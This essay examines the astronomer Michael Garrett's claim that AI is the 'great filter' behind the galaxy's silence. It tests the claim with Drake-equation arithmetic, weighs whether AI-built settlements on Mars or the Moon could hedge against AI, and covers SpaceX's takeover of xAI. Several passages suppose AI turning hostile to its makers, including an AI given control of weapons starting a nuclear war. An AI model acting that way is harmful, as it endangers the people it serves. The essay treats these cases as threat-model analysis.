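The astronomer Michael Garrett argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that superintelligence tends to arrive before a technological species has settled other planets, and usually destroys it. AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on data and computing, while space travel develops more slowly because it has to deal with energy, materials and a hostile environment. If this is true everywhere, AI would be a "great filter", a barrier that stops almost all civilisations, and would help explain why astronomers have found no sign of any others.

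Garrett tests the idea with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending radio signals at any one time:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*t × *L*

The first three terms of the Drake equation are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, and the number of suitable planets around each such star. Their product is about 0.1 a year. The next three are the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then technology, and an optimistic guess for their product is also 0.1. The number of transmitting civilisations in the galaxy, *N*, is then about 0.01*L*, where *L* is the number of years that a civilisation keeps transmitting. If AI ends civilisations after 100 to 200 years, *N* is one or two, so it is unsurprising that we have not heard from another.

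The lack of detected signals is consistent with a short *L*, but also with a much longer one. Garrett's figure of 100 to 200 years comes from his scenario about AI, not from the calculation. If civilisations lasted a million years, there would be 10,000 in the galaxy, or about one for every ten million stars. One of the surveys he cites covered 1,327 nearby stars, so it would have had roughly a 1 in 7,500 chance of including even one of these civilisations.

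The biological terms are even less certain. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1. If the right value is one in a million, ours would probably be the only civilisation in the galaxy even if civilisations lasted a million years. The sky would then be silent because life or intelligence is rare, and the silence would not be evidence about AI. Civilisations might also stop leaking radio waves as their technology improves, so *L* could be short even if they survive.

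A filter also has to stop nearly every civilisation. Suppose 999 in a thousand destroyed themselves after 150 years, and the other survived and transmitted for a billion years. The average *L* would be about a million years, giving 10,000 civilisations again. Garrett's *N* of one or two therefore requires that hardly any species regulates AI well or settles space first. That seems unlikely to hold on every world. For example, a species that evolved on a small planet with weak gravity would find it much easier to reach orbit, and might have settlements long before it had computers.

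The most serious difficulty is that a superintelligence might survive its makers and be easier to detect than they were. Garrett himself says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of any such civilisation as further evidence of a filter, but a filter that killed only the makers would not explain it. Either the machines usually stay quiet, as some researchers expect, or they die too. In one scenario Garrett describes, armies give AI control of their weapons and it starts a nuclear war before it is clever enough to survive one. That AI would be much less capable than a superintelligence, and a self-sufficient settlement might well outlive the war.

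Garrett's claim that advanced AI arrives before self-sufficient settlements doesn't depend on astronomical evidence. It has good support from our own civilisation, the only one people can observe, where AI is proving famous theorems while the longest stay on another world is still the three days that Apollo 17's crew spent on the Moon in 1972. He wants governments to regulate AI, though he doubts this will work because countries will be tempted to bend the rules. He also wants them to speed up settlement, partly so that isolated settlements could test advanced AI without endangering everyone. But those tests would have the same timing problem as the hedge, because they need settlements that don't exist yet.

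### Settlements built by AI

AI might also close the gap by making settlement much faster, and Garrett expects it to be a key tool for this. Robots could build habitats, farms and factories before anyone arrived, and AI could design simpler ways to make chips and medicines. Automation would also change Salotti's calculation. If machines did nine-tenths of the shared work in the simplified example, 11 people could do the rest, and the minimum population would depend on genetics instead of labour.

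AI might shorten a century of engineering to a decade or two, although some steps would still be slow. Launch opportunities to Mars would come every 26 months, at least with rockets like today's, and children would take about twenty years to grow up.

A settlement built by a superintelligence would be a flawed hedge against AI. Suppose a superintelligence appears in 2030 and could build a Mars city by 2040. If it is hostile, it has no reason to build a refuge for people, who probably won't need one if it is friendly. The city would be most useful if the first superintelligence was safe but a later one, made by someone else, was not. Even then, its residents would depend on machines they might not understand well enough to inspect.

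A self-sufficient settlement is more likely to be built in time if AI becomes an excellent engineer but a shortage of computing power or experiments then holds it back for several decades. AI could then help people finish the settlement before anything more dangerous arrives, though the settlers would still need to be able to repair their life support without it. In any of these futures, AI-built settlements could also protect people from an asteroid or a nuclear war, since neither danger comes from the AI that built them.

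SpaceX is already combining AI and space technology. In February 2026 it took over Musk's AI company xAI, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Fortune. SpaceX expects to begin launching orbital data centres as early as 2028, powered by sunlight that is almost uninterrupted in the right orbit. The factories it wants on the Moon would add more data centres. SpaceX writes in the prospectus that the rise of AI makes its mission more urgent, because AI can speed up space exploration and data centres are straining Earth's power supply. It does not give a possible need to escape from AI as a reason.

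The company's spending has followed the same priorities. In the first three months of 2026, its capital spending was $7.7 billion on AI and $1.1 billion on its space business, though it also spent $930 million on Starship research. If the lunar city grows up around factories for AI satellites, it will have more computing power and automation per resident than any city on Earth. That would help it survive the loss of supplies from Earth, but would also make it one of the worst places to be if the AI turned hostile.

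SpaceX's settlement plans are tied to its AI business, which complicates any plan to delay AI while people build a refuge. A strict limit on AI computing would remove the main commercial reason for SpaceX to build factories on the Moon, and without the factories it might not build the city. In the short term, though, a limit might help settlement. The AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, while Starlink and its related services made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. If SpaceX spent less on AI, it could spend more of that profit on settlement, but its shareholders would have to accept a project with no obvious customers.
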